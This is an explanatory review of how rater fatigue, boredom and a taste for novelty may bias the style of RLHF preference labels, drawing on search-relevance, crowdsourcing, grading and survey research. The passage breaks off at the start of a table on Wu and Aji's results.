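# How rater fatigue, boredom and taste for novelty bias the style of AI preference data

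## How raters' choices become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for adjusting a language model so that its responses better match what people prefer. Developers pay or ask people, called *raters*, to choose between two responses to the same prompt. They record each choice as a *preference label* and train the model towards the sort of response that raters pick.

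Raters judge many pairs in a row, which can tire and bore them. If tired or bored raters favour certain styles, such as longer answers or unusual phrasing, their labels will reflect that preference and the model may learn it. Few researchers have looked for this effect in preference labelling, and much of the relevant evidence comes from related fields such as search-relevance labelling, crowdsourcing and survey research.

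### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a news article. Response A gives the facts correctly in three plain sentences. Response B contains an error but sets out its points under neat headings. A rater reads both and picks A. The resulting record contains the prompt, both responses and the choice, but usually not why the rater chose A or how many pairs the rater had already judged that day.

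Developers then use a large set of such labels to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an open reward-model project, remains the dominant choice in open work. It assumes that the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their scores:

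P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, so the model predicts that raters will choose A with odds of e to 1 (about 2.7 to 1), or 73% of the time. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

Training penalizes the reward model for bad predictions, and the penalty is called the loss. With the scores above, a label that favours A gives a loss of −log(0.73), or 0.31, while a label that favours B gives 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss over all the labels, so features that regularly accompany the winning response tend to acquire higher scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using this method for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI.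 Contractors ranked four to nine responses for each of about 33,000 training prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

The last step needs no raters. Developers let the language model they want to improve, now called the *policy*, answer new prompts, and adjust it to make the kinds of response that the reward model scores highly more likely. This alone would make the policy drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting model. This is the KL penalty, named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The more probable a response is under the policy than under the starting model, the larger the deduction.

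The KL coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β means more aggressive optimization. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, used 0.05. Scales differ between projects, but setting β too low can make a policy collapse. In experiments for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which used a language model as the judge, some policies with a low β ended up answering "no" to almost every statement.

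Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labelled pairs. With either method, the signal comes from the labels, which do not record whether a rater chose a response for its content or its style. In *Lecture 8* of a public course on RLHF, Lambert points out that a single score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the rater's psychology and the interface.

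### What a rater's working session looks like

Developers publish little about how they collect labels. Lambert calls label collection the most opaque part of the training that follows pretraining, and says labs normally don't release their instructions to raters. OpenAI released its full InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), part of a series that grades AI companies on disclosure, reports that every company in the 2023 edition was opaque about data labour. Some of the disclosures for the 2024 edition were statements that a company used no human labour to create training data. Most published information about raters' working conditions comes from research projects and open data sets, which may not resemble the large commercial operations.

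Even among these, the pace varies widely. For *Cheems* (2025), a Chinese reward-model project, 29 professional raters each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in eight hours of active labelling a day, or one every twelve minutes. They could look things up while labelling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 20 raters spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, and together they produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months.

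Other projects break the work into short sessions. Crowdworkers for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) judged 20 pairs per session and could sign up for more than one. In *Cultivating Pluralism*, which drew on 3,603 raters in five countries, the median rater made 67 comparisons over 26 conversations, while the busiest completed 249 conversations. Uneven workloads matter because the busiest raters' state while working has more influence on the data. For OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), a question-answering model that browses the web, five contractors supplied about half the data.

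Pay also varies widely. The crowdworkers for *Artificial Hivemind* earned about $15 an hour on average, and the vendor for *Cultivating Pluralism* paid $28 to $90 depending on country and education. The highest documented rates went to specialists recruited for *JudgmentBench* (2026), an evaluation study rather than a source of training data, who typically earned $100 to $150. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), one of the few large open sets of human preference labels, reports only that one of its two vendors paid at least the local minimum wage. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the available figure is a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per label. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour regardless of output, but kept only raters who met a minimum for speed and for agreement with the researchers.

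Studies differ in whether they tell raters to apply set criteria or their own opinions. Ouyang and colleagues gave their raters detailed criteria for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. They also explicitly tried to control how raters treated length, warning against "overly long or rambling answers" in the guidelines for final evaluations. Participants in *Cultivating Pluralism* received nearly the opposite instructions, which were to rely on personal opinion, take their time and read each response carefully.

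There is only a little evidence on how raters feel about the work. Nineteen InstructGPT raters answered a voluntary survey by Ouyang and colleagues. About a third (31.6%) agreed that the task was repetitive and slightly more disagreed, while all but one found it enjoyable and engaging. Nineteen volunteers are too few to show how common boredom is, and these raters had unusually varied prompts and close contact with the researchers.

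### States, traits and style

*Style* means the features of a response that can change while its content stays the same, such as length, formatting, word choice and tone. Style and content can't always be separated, since a longer answer often contains more information.

A *rater state* is a temporary condition of the rater. *Fatigue* is a decline in the effort or attention a rater gives each judgment as work goes on. *Boredom* is an unpleasant feeling of being under-engaged that prompts the rater to look for something different. The two often occur together, but a rater can be tired by absorbing work or bored ten minutes into an easy batch. *Novelty preference* means choosing a response because it differs from what the rater has recently seen. Boredom can cause it, but a rested rater may show it too.

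A rater's lasting traits, such as dialect or age, may well affect which phrasing sounds natural, and rater pools can be lopsided. About three quarters of the InstructGPT survey respondents were under 35, and more of them were Filipino or Bangladeshi than American. But a preference that comes from dialect persists throughout the working day, while states such as fatigue and boredom come and go. Researchers can therefore look for trait effects by comparing different raters and for state effects by comparing the same rater at different moments.

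The same rater can choose differently at different times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier answers, and chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 students rated responses one at a time and, on another occasion, chose between the same responses in pairs. The two formats gave the same preference 60% of the time. Differences between raters, such as age and dialect, cannot explain either result. But neither study measured fatigue or boredom, and close calls would produce much the same figures.

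Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, modify the Bradley–Terry model by letting the score depend on the rater's state. The reward model then fits an average over the states in which raters worked. They focus on emotional strain, which they suspect makes raters favour comforting answers. They offer a hypothesis without measurements, partly because the available data sets seldom include time on task, breaks or workload.

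### Two weights and three cases

For questions about style it helps to split the score in two. Write the log-odds of choosing A over B as

(content weight × content difference) + (style weight × style difference)

The *style weight* is how much a style feature affects a rater's choice between answers with equal content. It can be nonzero even when the rater is fresh, since good formatting can make an answer easier to use. Bias here means a departure from what the same rater would choose when fresh.

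A state such as fatigue or boredom can change the weights a rater gives to content and style in three ways. It can shrink both by the same proportion, so the rater chooses less consistently but still gives content and style the same relative importance. It can shrink only the content weight, as might happen when a tired rater stops checking facts but still notices headings. Or it can change the style weight, as when a bored rater starts to enjoy odd phrasing for its own sake.

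In this invented example, a fresh rater has a content weight of 2 and a style weight of 1, and every difference equals one unit. The percentages follow from the formula.

| Rater | Picks the better content when the other response has the better style | Picks the better style when content is equal | Picks the better content when style is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh (2 and 1) | 73% | 73% | 88% |
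| Both weights halved (1 and 0.5) | 62% | 62% | 73% |
| Content weight halved (1 and 1) | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Style weight doubled (2 and 2) | 50% | 88% | 88% |

The last two rows match in the first column, where content favors one response and style favors the other. From such pairs alone, researchers could not tell whether raters had stopped caring about content or started caring more about style. They could tell by using pairs whose responses are equal in either content or style.

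Halving the weights on both content and style halves every score difference that the reward model learns. The responses stay in the same order, and at the theoretical optimum the effect on the policy is the same as doubling the KL penalty β, so a developer can undo it by halving β. But if the ratio of the weights changes, no choice of β restores the balance between content and style.

### Why more labels cure noise but not a shared tilt

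Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless or exhausted rater as someone who sometimes flips a coin. Coin flips favour neither response, so they cancel out across many labels and leave the preference of the attentive raters. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, while the majority of three raters agreed 77% of the time. They still usually collected one label per comparison, because they preferred having more comparisons to having more reliable labels.

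Random labels shrink the weights on content and style nearly in proportion, so they change the balance between the two only a little. If half of the fresh rater's labels were coin flips, the log-odds for a pure content difference would fall from 2 to 0.80 and those for a pure style difference from 1 to 0.47. Style would then count for 59% as much as content, up from 50%, because random labels flatten strong preferences more than weak ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a related effect from early experiments, which it describes as under-studied. Reward models trained on a mixture of opposing preferences tended to rely on plain text format.

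A bias that many raters share does not average out as labels accumulate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which a fifth of labels come from raters in a state that raises their chance of choosing one kind of response by 15 percentage points, which moves the average by 3 points. With 100 independent labels on evenly matched pairs, random error is about 5 points and hides the shift. With 10,000 labels, the error falls to half a point, while the shift is still 3 points. A reward model therefore learns the bias more reliably from the larger data set.

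Agreement between raters does little to rule out bias, because raters who share a bias agree with one another. Attention tests can miss bias too. *Cultivating Pluralism* used tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt, such as an essay for a school project shown beside a recipe and a joke. These tests catch raters who have stopped reading, but not those who skim for relevance and then pick the better-looking answer.

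Fatigue, boredom or a taste for novelty would bias style if it lowered the weight raters give to content without a matching drop in the weight they give to style, or if it changed the style weight directly. The effect would also have to run in the same direction for enough raters to survive averaging. It is also unclear which direction that would be, since a bored rater might reward the unfamiliar, while a tired one might settle for whatever reads most easily.

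## What time on task does to judgments

Judgments change over hours of work. The best evidence comes from people who label search results, because search companies log large numbers of labels with the time of each. However, those raters score one document at a time instead of choosing between two. A rater who becomes more generous gives higher scores, but being equally generous to both responses in a pair does not change which one the rater chooses. Surveys that ask people to make a series of choices are closer to preference labelling, but most stop after fewer than twenty choices.

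### Search raters become more lenient

Search companies pay people to grade how well web pages answer queries, and use the grades to compare versions of their search engines. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) analysed several hundred thousand such grades from Microsoft's Bing. Raters graded each page as bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect, considering qualities such as topic, authority and recency. The researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100, with 25 points between adjacent grades.

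The study defined a session as a string of labels from one rater with no break longer than an hour. Cut-offs anywhere from 30 minutes to several hours made little difference. Within a session, the platform randomly mixed the queries and pages available at the time, so raters should not have seen better pages later in a session.

A plain average over all raters would mislead if lenient people happened to work longer sessions. Thomas and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, which gives each rater a separate baseline and estimates the effect of time that all raters share. In outline:

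score = overall average + rater's own offset + (effect per hour × hours into the session) + random error

Scores rose by an estimated 1.09 points per hour of work. A second model, which counted labels instead of hours, gave an increase of 0.013 points per label. The two estimates agree if a rater completes about 84 labels an hour. Four hours of work would raise scores by a little over 4 points, equivalent to moving about one page in six up by a grade.

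Scores also became less varied, with the gap between consecutive scores shrinking by 0.016 points per label. Raters sped up too, by an average of 0.16 seconds per label. That rate can't continue for long, because after a hundred labels raters would be spending 16 seconds less on each one.

Thomas and colleagues think the most likely cause is mental fatigue. Checking a page for expertise or geographic fit takes effort, and a tired rater may find it easier to assume that the page is adequate. Practice could explain the faster work, but they doubt that it would also make scores converge on "good". They also mention that the interface may have made the better grades easier to click.

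The case for fatigue is weaker because the session analysis did not compare late labels with known correct answers. It shows that raters became more lenient and less discriminating, but not whether they made more mistakes. The model also gives each rater a single baseline for all sessions, so if people work longer on days when they feel generous, the result would look like a rise in leniency over time.

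The raters had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and auditors checked their work. Microsoft paid them by the hour, so they gained little by rushing. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among raters with less training and more reason to hurry.

### The clock, the first label and the rater

Time of day had a larger effect than time in the session. Depending on the rater's local time, scores ranged from 3.79 points below average to 2.71 points above it. Raters were harshest between 2 and 6 a.m. and most generous in the morning and early afternoon. The pattern held after Thomas and colleagues adjusted for differences between raters, so it doesn't simply reflect who works at night. The 6.5-point gap between the harshest and most generous hours is about what six hours of session drift would produce.

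The day of the week mattered less, with effects ranging from −1.02 to +1.22 points, and the pattern varied by country. Raters in the United States were more generous at weekends, and raters in Spain gave very low scores on Mondays.

The session effect also changed direction with the time of day, with scores rising the longer people worked during the day but falling overnight. Thomas and colleagues report that the rise was 23 times higher at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. and that it reversed, at −16 times, at 10 p.m. These can hardly be multiples of the average of 1.09 points, since 23 times that would be 25 points an hour, so the direction is easier to interpret than the size. A steep rise at 8 a.m. is also hard to explain by tiredness, unless those raters had started before dawn.

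A condition that many raters share can affect a company's quality metrics. In April 2021, a Bing quality score that normally moved by about 0.1 points from day to day fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight, then returned to normal when the company collected new labels. The drop coincided with the start of a major religious festival, and most of the largest changes came from countries where many people observe it. Thomas and colleagues suspect that some raters were tired or hungry, but did not interview the raters.

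In a set of over 300,000 labels from almost 600 raters, the first label of a session acted as an anchor, pulling later labels towards it. After a first label of "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect". After a first label of "bad", they were 9% more likely to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". The effect was strongest on the second label and disappeared some time after the tenth. Earlier experiments reviewed by Thomas and colleagues found effects in both directions. In one, raters who had just seen twenty poor documents scored the next ones higher.

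All these effects are small compared with the differences between individual raters. In the session model, raters' baselines ranged from 7 to 79 points, and the middle half spanned 13 points, three times the drift over a four-hour session. But personal differences tend to cancel out across a large pool of raters, while a drift that most of them share remains.

### Stable accuracy over months

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) did not find the drop in quality that they had expected fatigue to cause. They studied about nine million pieces of work from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Crowdworkers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked whether such questions and answers were right. The busiest 1% of those describing images each worked the equivalent of an estimated 45 eight-hour days.

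The researchers followed workers who completed at least 100 tasks. They counted an answer as correct if a majority of other workers accepted it, and scored the checking task by how often a worker agreed with the majority. They also tracked how repetitive the writing became by measuring the share of two-word sequences that were distinct.

| Task | Workers | Accuracy at start and end | Distinct word pairs at start and end |
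|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9%, 96.6% | 82.4%, 78.4% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4%, 87.5% | 60.7%, 54.0% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1%, 89.0% | – |

Hata and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,134 workers to test whether they did just enough to get paid. They randomly set the quality bar at 96% or 70% and showed some workers their running score. Average accuracy hardly differed between groups, ranging from 93% to 95%, but the bar affected who kept working. Of the 267 workers who faced the high bar and could see their score, 200 stopped once they fell below it.

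These results are compatible with Bing's because the two teams measured different things. Bing's raters drifted by a fraction of a grade on a scale with no clear right answer. Hata and colleagues measured whether an answer was correct, and people can save effort and still be correct. About 7% of the workers who described images and 2% of those who wrote questions relied on stock phrases that were true of almost any picture, so accuracy stayed high. Workers on the checking task also became about 25% faster. On both platforms, people sped up and their output became slightly more uniform.

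Hata and colleagues also used a different timescale, measuring time as a percentage of each worker's whole period on a task, which could last months. If a person tires during every session and recovers overnight, tired and fresh moments are spread across the whole period and the line stays flat. Their result is therefore good evidence against a slow decline over months, but weak evidence for or against fatigue within a single session.

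Selection probably contributed too. Only workers with a 95% approval rating could take part, and they could leave whenever they felt tired or feared rejection. Raters on an hourly contract may have more reason to keep working.

Preference-labelling projects resemble both settings. Some pay by the hour, as Bing did, and some drop raters who fall below a quality threshold. If that threshold is based on questions with clear answers, measured quality could stay steady while raters grow more lenient or less discriminating on everything else.

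### Instructors become harsher

Tiredness may make people harsher judges. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) examined grades from a large public university that uses Canvas, a system for collecting and marking coursework. In a summary of the study, Wang reports that work graded later in a sequence tended to receive lower marks and more negative, less polite comments, and that the quality of the grading also fell.

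The Hechinger Report explains that Canvas lists students alphabetically by default, so instructors who follow the list grade the same students last every time. Students with surnames from U to Z received grades about 0.6 points lower on a 100-point scale than students earlier in the alphabet. The default order helps the researchers attribute this gap to grading order, because a student's place in the alphabet should have little to do with the quality of the work.

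The effect, 0.6 points, is about as small as the hourly drift at Bing, but it runs in the opposite direction from Bing's daytime drift. An instructor could save effort by assuming that work is adequate, so the lower marks and ruder comments fit irritation better than effort-saving, though the records don't include the instructors' moods. According to ScienceAlert's *Your initials could seriously impact the grade you receive for an assignment*, the bias was strongest in the social sciences and humanities, possibly because their assignments are more open to interpretation. Many preference comparisons are also open to interpretation.

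### Why leniency cancels in a side-by-side choice

Suppose a rater has become 5 points more generous since the morning. When the rater compares two responses side by side, the change applies to both:

(quality of A + 5) − (quality of B + 5) = quality of A − quality of B

The rater makes the same choice as before, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. A side-by-side comparison therefore removes any uniform drift, whether upward, as at Bing during the day, or downward, as among the instructors. It also removes lasting differences in harshness, so a rater with a baseline of 7 and one with a baseline of 79 may make the same choices.

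The drift does not cancel out if it favours one response. In the invented example below, response A is accurate but plain. Response B contains an error but has neat headings, which the rater values at 10 points.

| Rater | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 75 | 50 + 10 = 60 | A, by 15 |
| More generous to both by 5 points | 80 | 65 | A, by 15 |
| Assumes that both are accurate | 75 | 75 + 10 = 85 | B, by 10 |

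The average score rises in both the second and third rows, so a rise like the one at Bing could come from harmless generosity or from a failure to check. The shrinking variation in Bing's scores suggests a failure to check, because generosity alone would raise the scores of good and bad pages equally. This evidence is weak, though, because scores near the top of a scale have no room to rise and would bunch together anyway. Telling the two causes apart would require a record of the style and accuracy of what raters were judging, and Thomas and colleagues did not analyse their labels that way.

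Drift also doesn't cancel out if raters score the two responses at different times. Thomas and colleagues warn that one version of a search engine could gain several points because raters scored it at lunchtime and the other version before dawn. The same could happen to a developer who collects scores for single responses and later turns them into pairs. If a new model writes longer answers and raters score its batch at a time of day when they are more generous, the data will seem to show a preference for length. Mixing both models' responses within each batch prevents this.

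Some biases favor one response in a pair from the start of the task. Bing's raters gave higher scores to sites they had seen before and tended to prefer whichever set of results was on the left. If the software places responses at random, the preference for the left becomes noise, but the preference for the familiar still biases the data because some styles are more familiar than others.

### Longer runs and falling agreement

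A tired rater may also become less consistent. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded when each label was made as raters judged the emotional tone of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Three students, all native speakers, labelled seven batches of 500 tweets after a training round. Their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

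The researchers looked for what they call autopilot, in which a rater repeats the same label without much thought. Runs of identical labels grew from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two of the three students, who also produced more runs of five or more.

Some runs occur by chance, and their expected length depends on how often a rater uses each label:

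average run length = 1 / (1 − chance that two labels in a row match)

In the finished data set, about 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If tweets in those proportions appeared in random order, a fully attentive rater's runs of the same label would average about 1.6 tweets. A rater who labeled 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average almost 1.9. The longer runs might therefore mean that two students had started to label more tweets neutral or negative, either to save effort or because they had reconsidered their judgments.

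The students' speed did not predict agreement. They went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but they sped up most early on, while agreement was still high. The time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet was a better predictor. Agreement was 98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 65 for those whose first and last labels were more than a day apart.

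Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who work at the same time have similar energy levels and read borderline cases similarly. Students who label the same tweet within a minute of each other may also be sitting together and talking, which would raise agreement for a different reason. The later batches had the longest gaps and overlapped with tests and deadlines, so fatigue, changing standards and exam pressure are hard to separate. The whole autopilot result also comes from two of the three students.

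In preference labelling, a rater on autopilot would keep choosing the response on the same side of the screen. If the software randomizes the sides, these choices add noise but don't favour any style. They would also be easy to spot, since a rater who chooses left and right equally often should average only two choices in a row on the same side.

Few figures exist for fatigue in preference labelling itself. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) compares three ways to record a preference between language-model responses. One group of raters made a plain choice, another used a five-point scale, and a third moved sliders to show support for and opposition to each response. Du reports that quality declined by 0.08 per hour with plain choices, 0.06 with the scale and 0.03 with the sliders.

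The paper doesn't define this measure of quality, state how long the sessions lasted or give any margin of error. If the measure runs from 0 to 1, like the paper's agreement scores, a loss of 0.08 an hour would come to 0.64 over an eight-hour day, nearly all of the plain-choice group's average agreement of 0.67. Each group had only five raters, so one or two people who tired quickly could account for the difference between methods. The figures are too poorly documented to show how fast raters tire, and they don't cover style.

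### Noise or a change in taste?

Economists have studied fatigue in choices more closely. In a stated-choice survey, respondents make a series of hypothetical decisions, such as whether to take a slow free road or a fast toll road. Researchers then use a model from the same family as Bradley–Terry to estimate how much weight people give to each attribute, such as time or price. They call a common multiplier on all the weights the *scale*. Choices become noisier when the scale falls, whereas a change in the ratio of the weights means that tastes have changed.

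For years the standard reference was a 1994 paper by Bradley and Daly, who found that scale fell as respondents worked through up to sixteen choices. In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) analysed five transport surveys in which each respondent made between eight and sixteen choices in random order. The random order matters because the effect of a run of hard questions near the end could otherwise be mistaken for fatigue.

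Hess and colleagues found no general fall in scale. In one sample of drivers in Atlanta, it rose by 23% between the first choice and the eighth, which suggests that people were learning how to answer. They suggest that the earlier result may reflect fatigue or boredom, because respondents in the 1994 survey chose between new pairings of the same nine options. If so, a rater who sees many near-identical responses might become more tired or bored than one who sees an equal number of varied ones.

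The relative weights did sometimes shift. In the same Atlanta sample, tolls and travel time came to matter more, and the inconvenience of finding extra carpool passengers came to matter less. Hess and colleagues regard such trends as possible signs of learning and describe most of the other variation as random. Allowing scale to change between choices barely changed their estimates of what people would pay to save time.

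Danish respondents who were not commuters favoured the left-hand option so strongly in their first choice that travel time had no detectable effect on it. This bias faded quickly. People evidently use shortcuts when a task is new as well as when they are tired, so a rater's first few labels may be a poor baseline for how they judge when they are not tired.

Results have also been stable over longer series of judgments. In *conjoint experiments*, survey respondents compare profiles with several randomly varied attributes. They typically make five to ten evaluations, but *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) cites a study that found much the same results with up to thirty. Many raters complete far more than thirty evaluations in a week.

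An average can hide a minority who behave differently. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, asked 624 people in Ireland to make sixteen choices between schemes to protect rare fish. Each scheme had a price and a number of species it would save, and respondents could also choose to do nothing. When the researchers assumed that everyone changed in the same way, the weight on species fell from 0.50 to 0.40 in the last four choices, and the weight on price fell from 0.019 to 0.014. Both weights moved towards zero, as they would if people were answering more carelessly.

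The results changed when the analysis allowed for several groups of respondents. About two-thirds were consistent throughout. The rest divided roughly equally between people whose choices became noisier or less noisy and people who changed how they weighted the attributes. About 12% of all respondents changed their weights in the last four choices. Their estimated weight on price rose about sixtyfold, and the number of species saved no longer had a detectable effect on what they chose. The sixtyfold rise is better understood as a switch to choosing by price than as a precise measurement.

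This is the more worrying pattern for preference data because it changes the balance between attributes. The evidence for it relies heavily on modelling. Campbell and colleagues did not measure fatigue directly and used the word for changes late in the series. They divided the series into early, middle and late phases wherever the division best fitted the data. They caution that noise and changes in taste are hard to tell apart, and their estimates of noise moved in opposite directions depending on whether the model allowed for separate groups.

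Researchers could look for the same pattern in preference labels. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* describes a formal test for fatigue. The test estimates how much each attribute's effect depends on the task's position in the series, sums the squares of those estimates, and compares the total with totals from resampled data. For preference labels, the attributes would include accuracy, length and formatting. A large total would show that the weights had changed, but a fall in scale could also produce one, so researchers would still have to check whether the weight on style had changed relative to the weight on accuracy.

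Researchers would also need to separate fatigue from practice, since both build up as a rater works. Exam research offers a suitable design. In *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) had 72 raters score spoken answers from the TOEFL English test under four schedules, which differed in total hours per day and in time worked without a pause. A preference-labelling version could compare each rater's weights just before and just after a half-hour break. Fatigue should at least partly wear off during the break, while skill gained through practice should remain.

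## How reduced effort gives style more weight

A tired rater may give style more weight without liking it more. Checking whether an answer is true takes work, while length, headings and a confident tone are obvious at a glance. A rater who makes less effort is therefore likely to lose information about content first. Researchers have measured parts of this process in preference labelling, but fatigue as its trigger is still an inference.

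### Settling for good enough

Survey researchers call this *satisficing*, which means settling for a good-enough judgment to save effort. The theory comes from the psychologist Jon Krosnick. According to *Dynamic Response Strategies*, a paper on questionnaires, a careful answer takes four steps. The respondent understands the question, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgment and picks the matching answer.

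*Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode*, a paper on health surveys, describes a weak and a strong form of satisficing. In the weak form, people take each step of answering less diligently. In the strong form, they skip searching for information and forming a judgment. For a preference rater, those two steps might mean looking up a date, testing code or comparing a summary with its source. A weak satisficer might check one claim out of five, and a strong one might choose after a glance at both responses.

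In Krosnick's theory, satisficing depends on the respondent's ability and motivation and on the difficulty of the task, so fatigue is only one possible cause. *Disentangling individual differences in cognitive response mechanisms for rating scale items* notes that satisficing can increase as people tire during a questionnaire, but that unmotivated people may satisfice from the first question. *Personality and Survey Satisficing* reviews several studies that link low interest in a survey's topic to more "don't know" answers. Raters may also start a session already worn out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain from labelling harmful content could carry over when the same workers switch to ranking responses.

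### What a rater goes by instead

Suppose content favours response A by one unit and style favours response B by one unit. A fresh rater has a content weight of 1.0 and a style weight of 0.2. The log-odds of choosing A are 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the rater picks A 69% of the time. Fatigue then lowers the content weight to 0.4, while the style weight stays at 0.2. The log-odds fall to 0.2, and the rater picks A 55% of the time. The weight of style relative to content has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, even though the rater's taste for style has not changed.

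If fatigue had shrunk both weights by the same proportion, to 0.4 and 0.08, the ratio would have stayed at 0.2 and the rater would have picked A 58% of the time. The gap between 55% and 58% is small here, but it matters more when the responses are closer in content. The last column of this table shows the case where A leads by only 0.3 units of content and B still leads by one unit of style.

| Rater | Content and style weights | Picks A when A leads by 1 unit of content | Picks A when A leads by 0.3 units |
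|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 1.0 and 0.2 | 69% | 52% |
| Both weights shrunk | 0.4 and 0.08 | 58% | 51% |
| Only content weight shrunk | 0.4 and 0.2 | 55% | 48% |

Only the rater in the last row chooses the worse content more than half the time. A reward model trained on that rater's labels would rank B above A.

A content weight of 0.4 could describe a rater who half-reads every pair, or one who checks content on 40% of pairs and judges the rest by style alone. In the second case, A wins 69% of the checked pairs and 45% of the unchecked ones, or 55% overall, as in the last row. If the rater instead flips a coin on the unchecked pairs, A wins 58% overall, as in the middle row. Whether reduced effort biases the labels therefore depends on how raters choose when they don't check content.

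Style could also gain weight in absolute terms, because a rater who hasn't checked an answer may treat a confident tone or a neat structure as evidence that the answer is right. The example leaves this out, so it may understate the effect.

The argument doesn't apply equally to every feature. Even a tired rater will notice obvious failures of content, such as a refusal to answer. Some features of style, such as length, make an answer take more effort to read, so a tired rater might prefer a short answer to a long one. The shift towards style should be largest where content is hard to check and style is easy to see.

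### How much of a response raters read

Raters leave text unread even at the start of their work. To see which parts, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of responses and had 300 crowdworkers, who each judged ten pairs, uncover it with a mouse. The workers rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response, but skipped more and more towards the end. They skipped an average of 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. The researchers conclude that raters often decide partway through.

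A rater who is making less effort could easily miss an error near the end of a response but would still notice its length and headings. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a public site where the French government collects preference data, cautions, without measuring the effect, that some users may not read both responses carefully or may go by length, tone or formatting.

Skipping words did not predict disagreement in the mouse-tracking study. Pairs of raters who agreed had uncovered 58% of the words on average, and those who disagreed had uncovered 57%. De Langis and colleagues suggest that skimming therefore does not necessarily harm quality. However, raters who skim may agree because they take the same shortcut.

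Reading speed is also hard to interpret, because a slow rater may be careful or may have been given a difficult pair. Raters who disagreed read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, probably because hard pairs take longer and also divide opinion. The researchers did not vary effort, and ten pairs are too few to show what happens as raters tire.

### Confident errors and short answers

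An answer's tone affects whether raters notice its mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models sound authoritative or cautious, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves and found more factual errors than the crowdworkers did, with a larger gap for authoritative answers. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

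In a related experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error while another gave the same answers an overall score. Refusals lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Workers also agreed more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64). This fits the idea that raters give most weight to what is easy to check, but a refusal may also be worse for the user than a small mistake.

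These crowdworkers were paying attention, since over 97% of the time they gave a lower score to planted answers taken from a different question. They also marked the planted answers as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers quickly form an impression of overall quality, which then affects how they judge each kind of error.

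The closest match to the worked example is *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), which compared crowdworkers with better-qualified raters. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways. Some answers were correct, while others contained factual errors or bad English, and each kind was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The judges were 377 crowdworkers and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom the researchers call experts.

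Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, in which a larger gap means that the higher-rated side wins more often. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, with about 174 points to one unit of log-odds, so the gaps can serve as rough content and style weights. The averages below come from the published ratings.

| Change to the answer | Cost with crowdworkers | Cost with experts |
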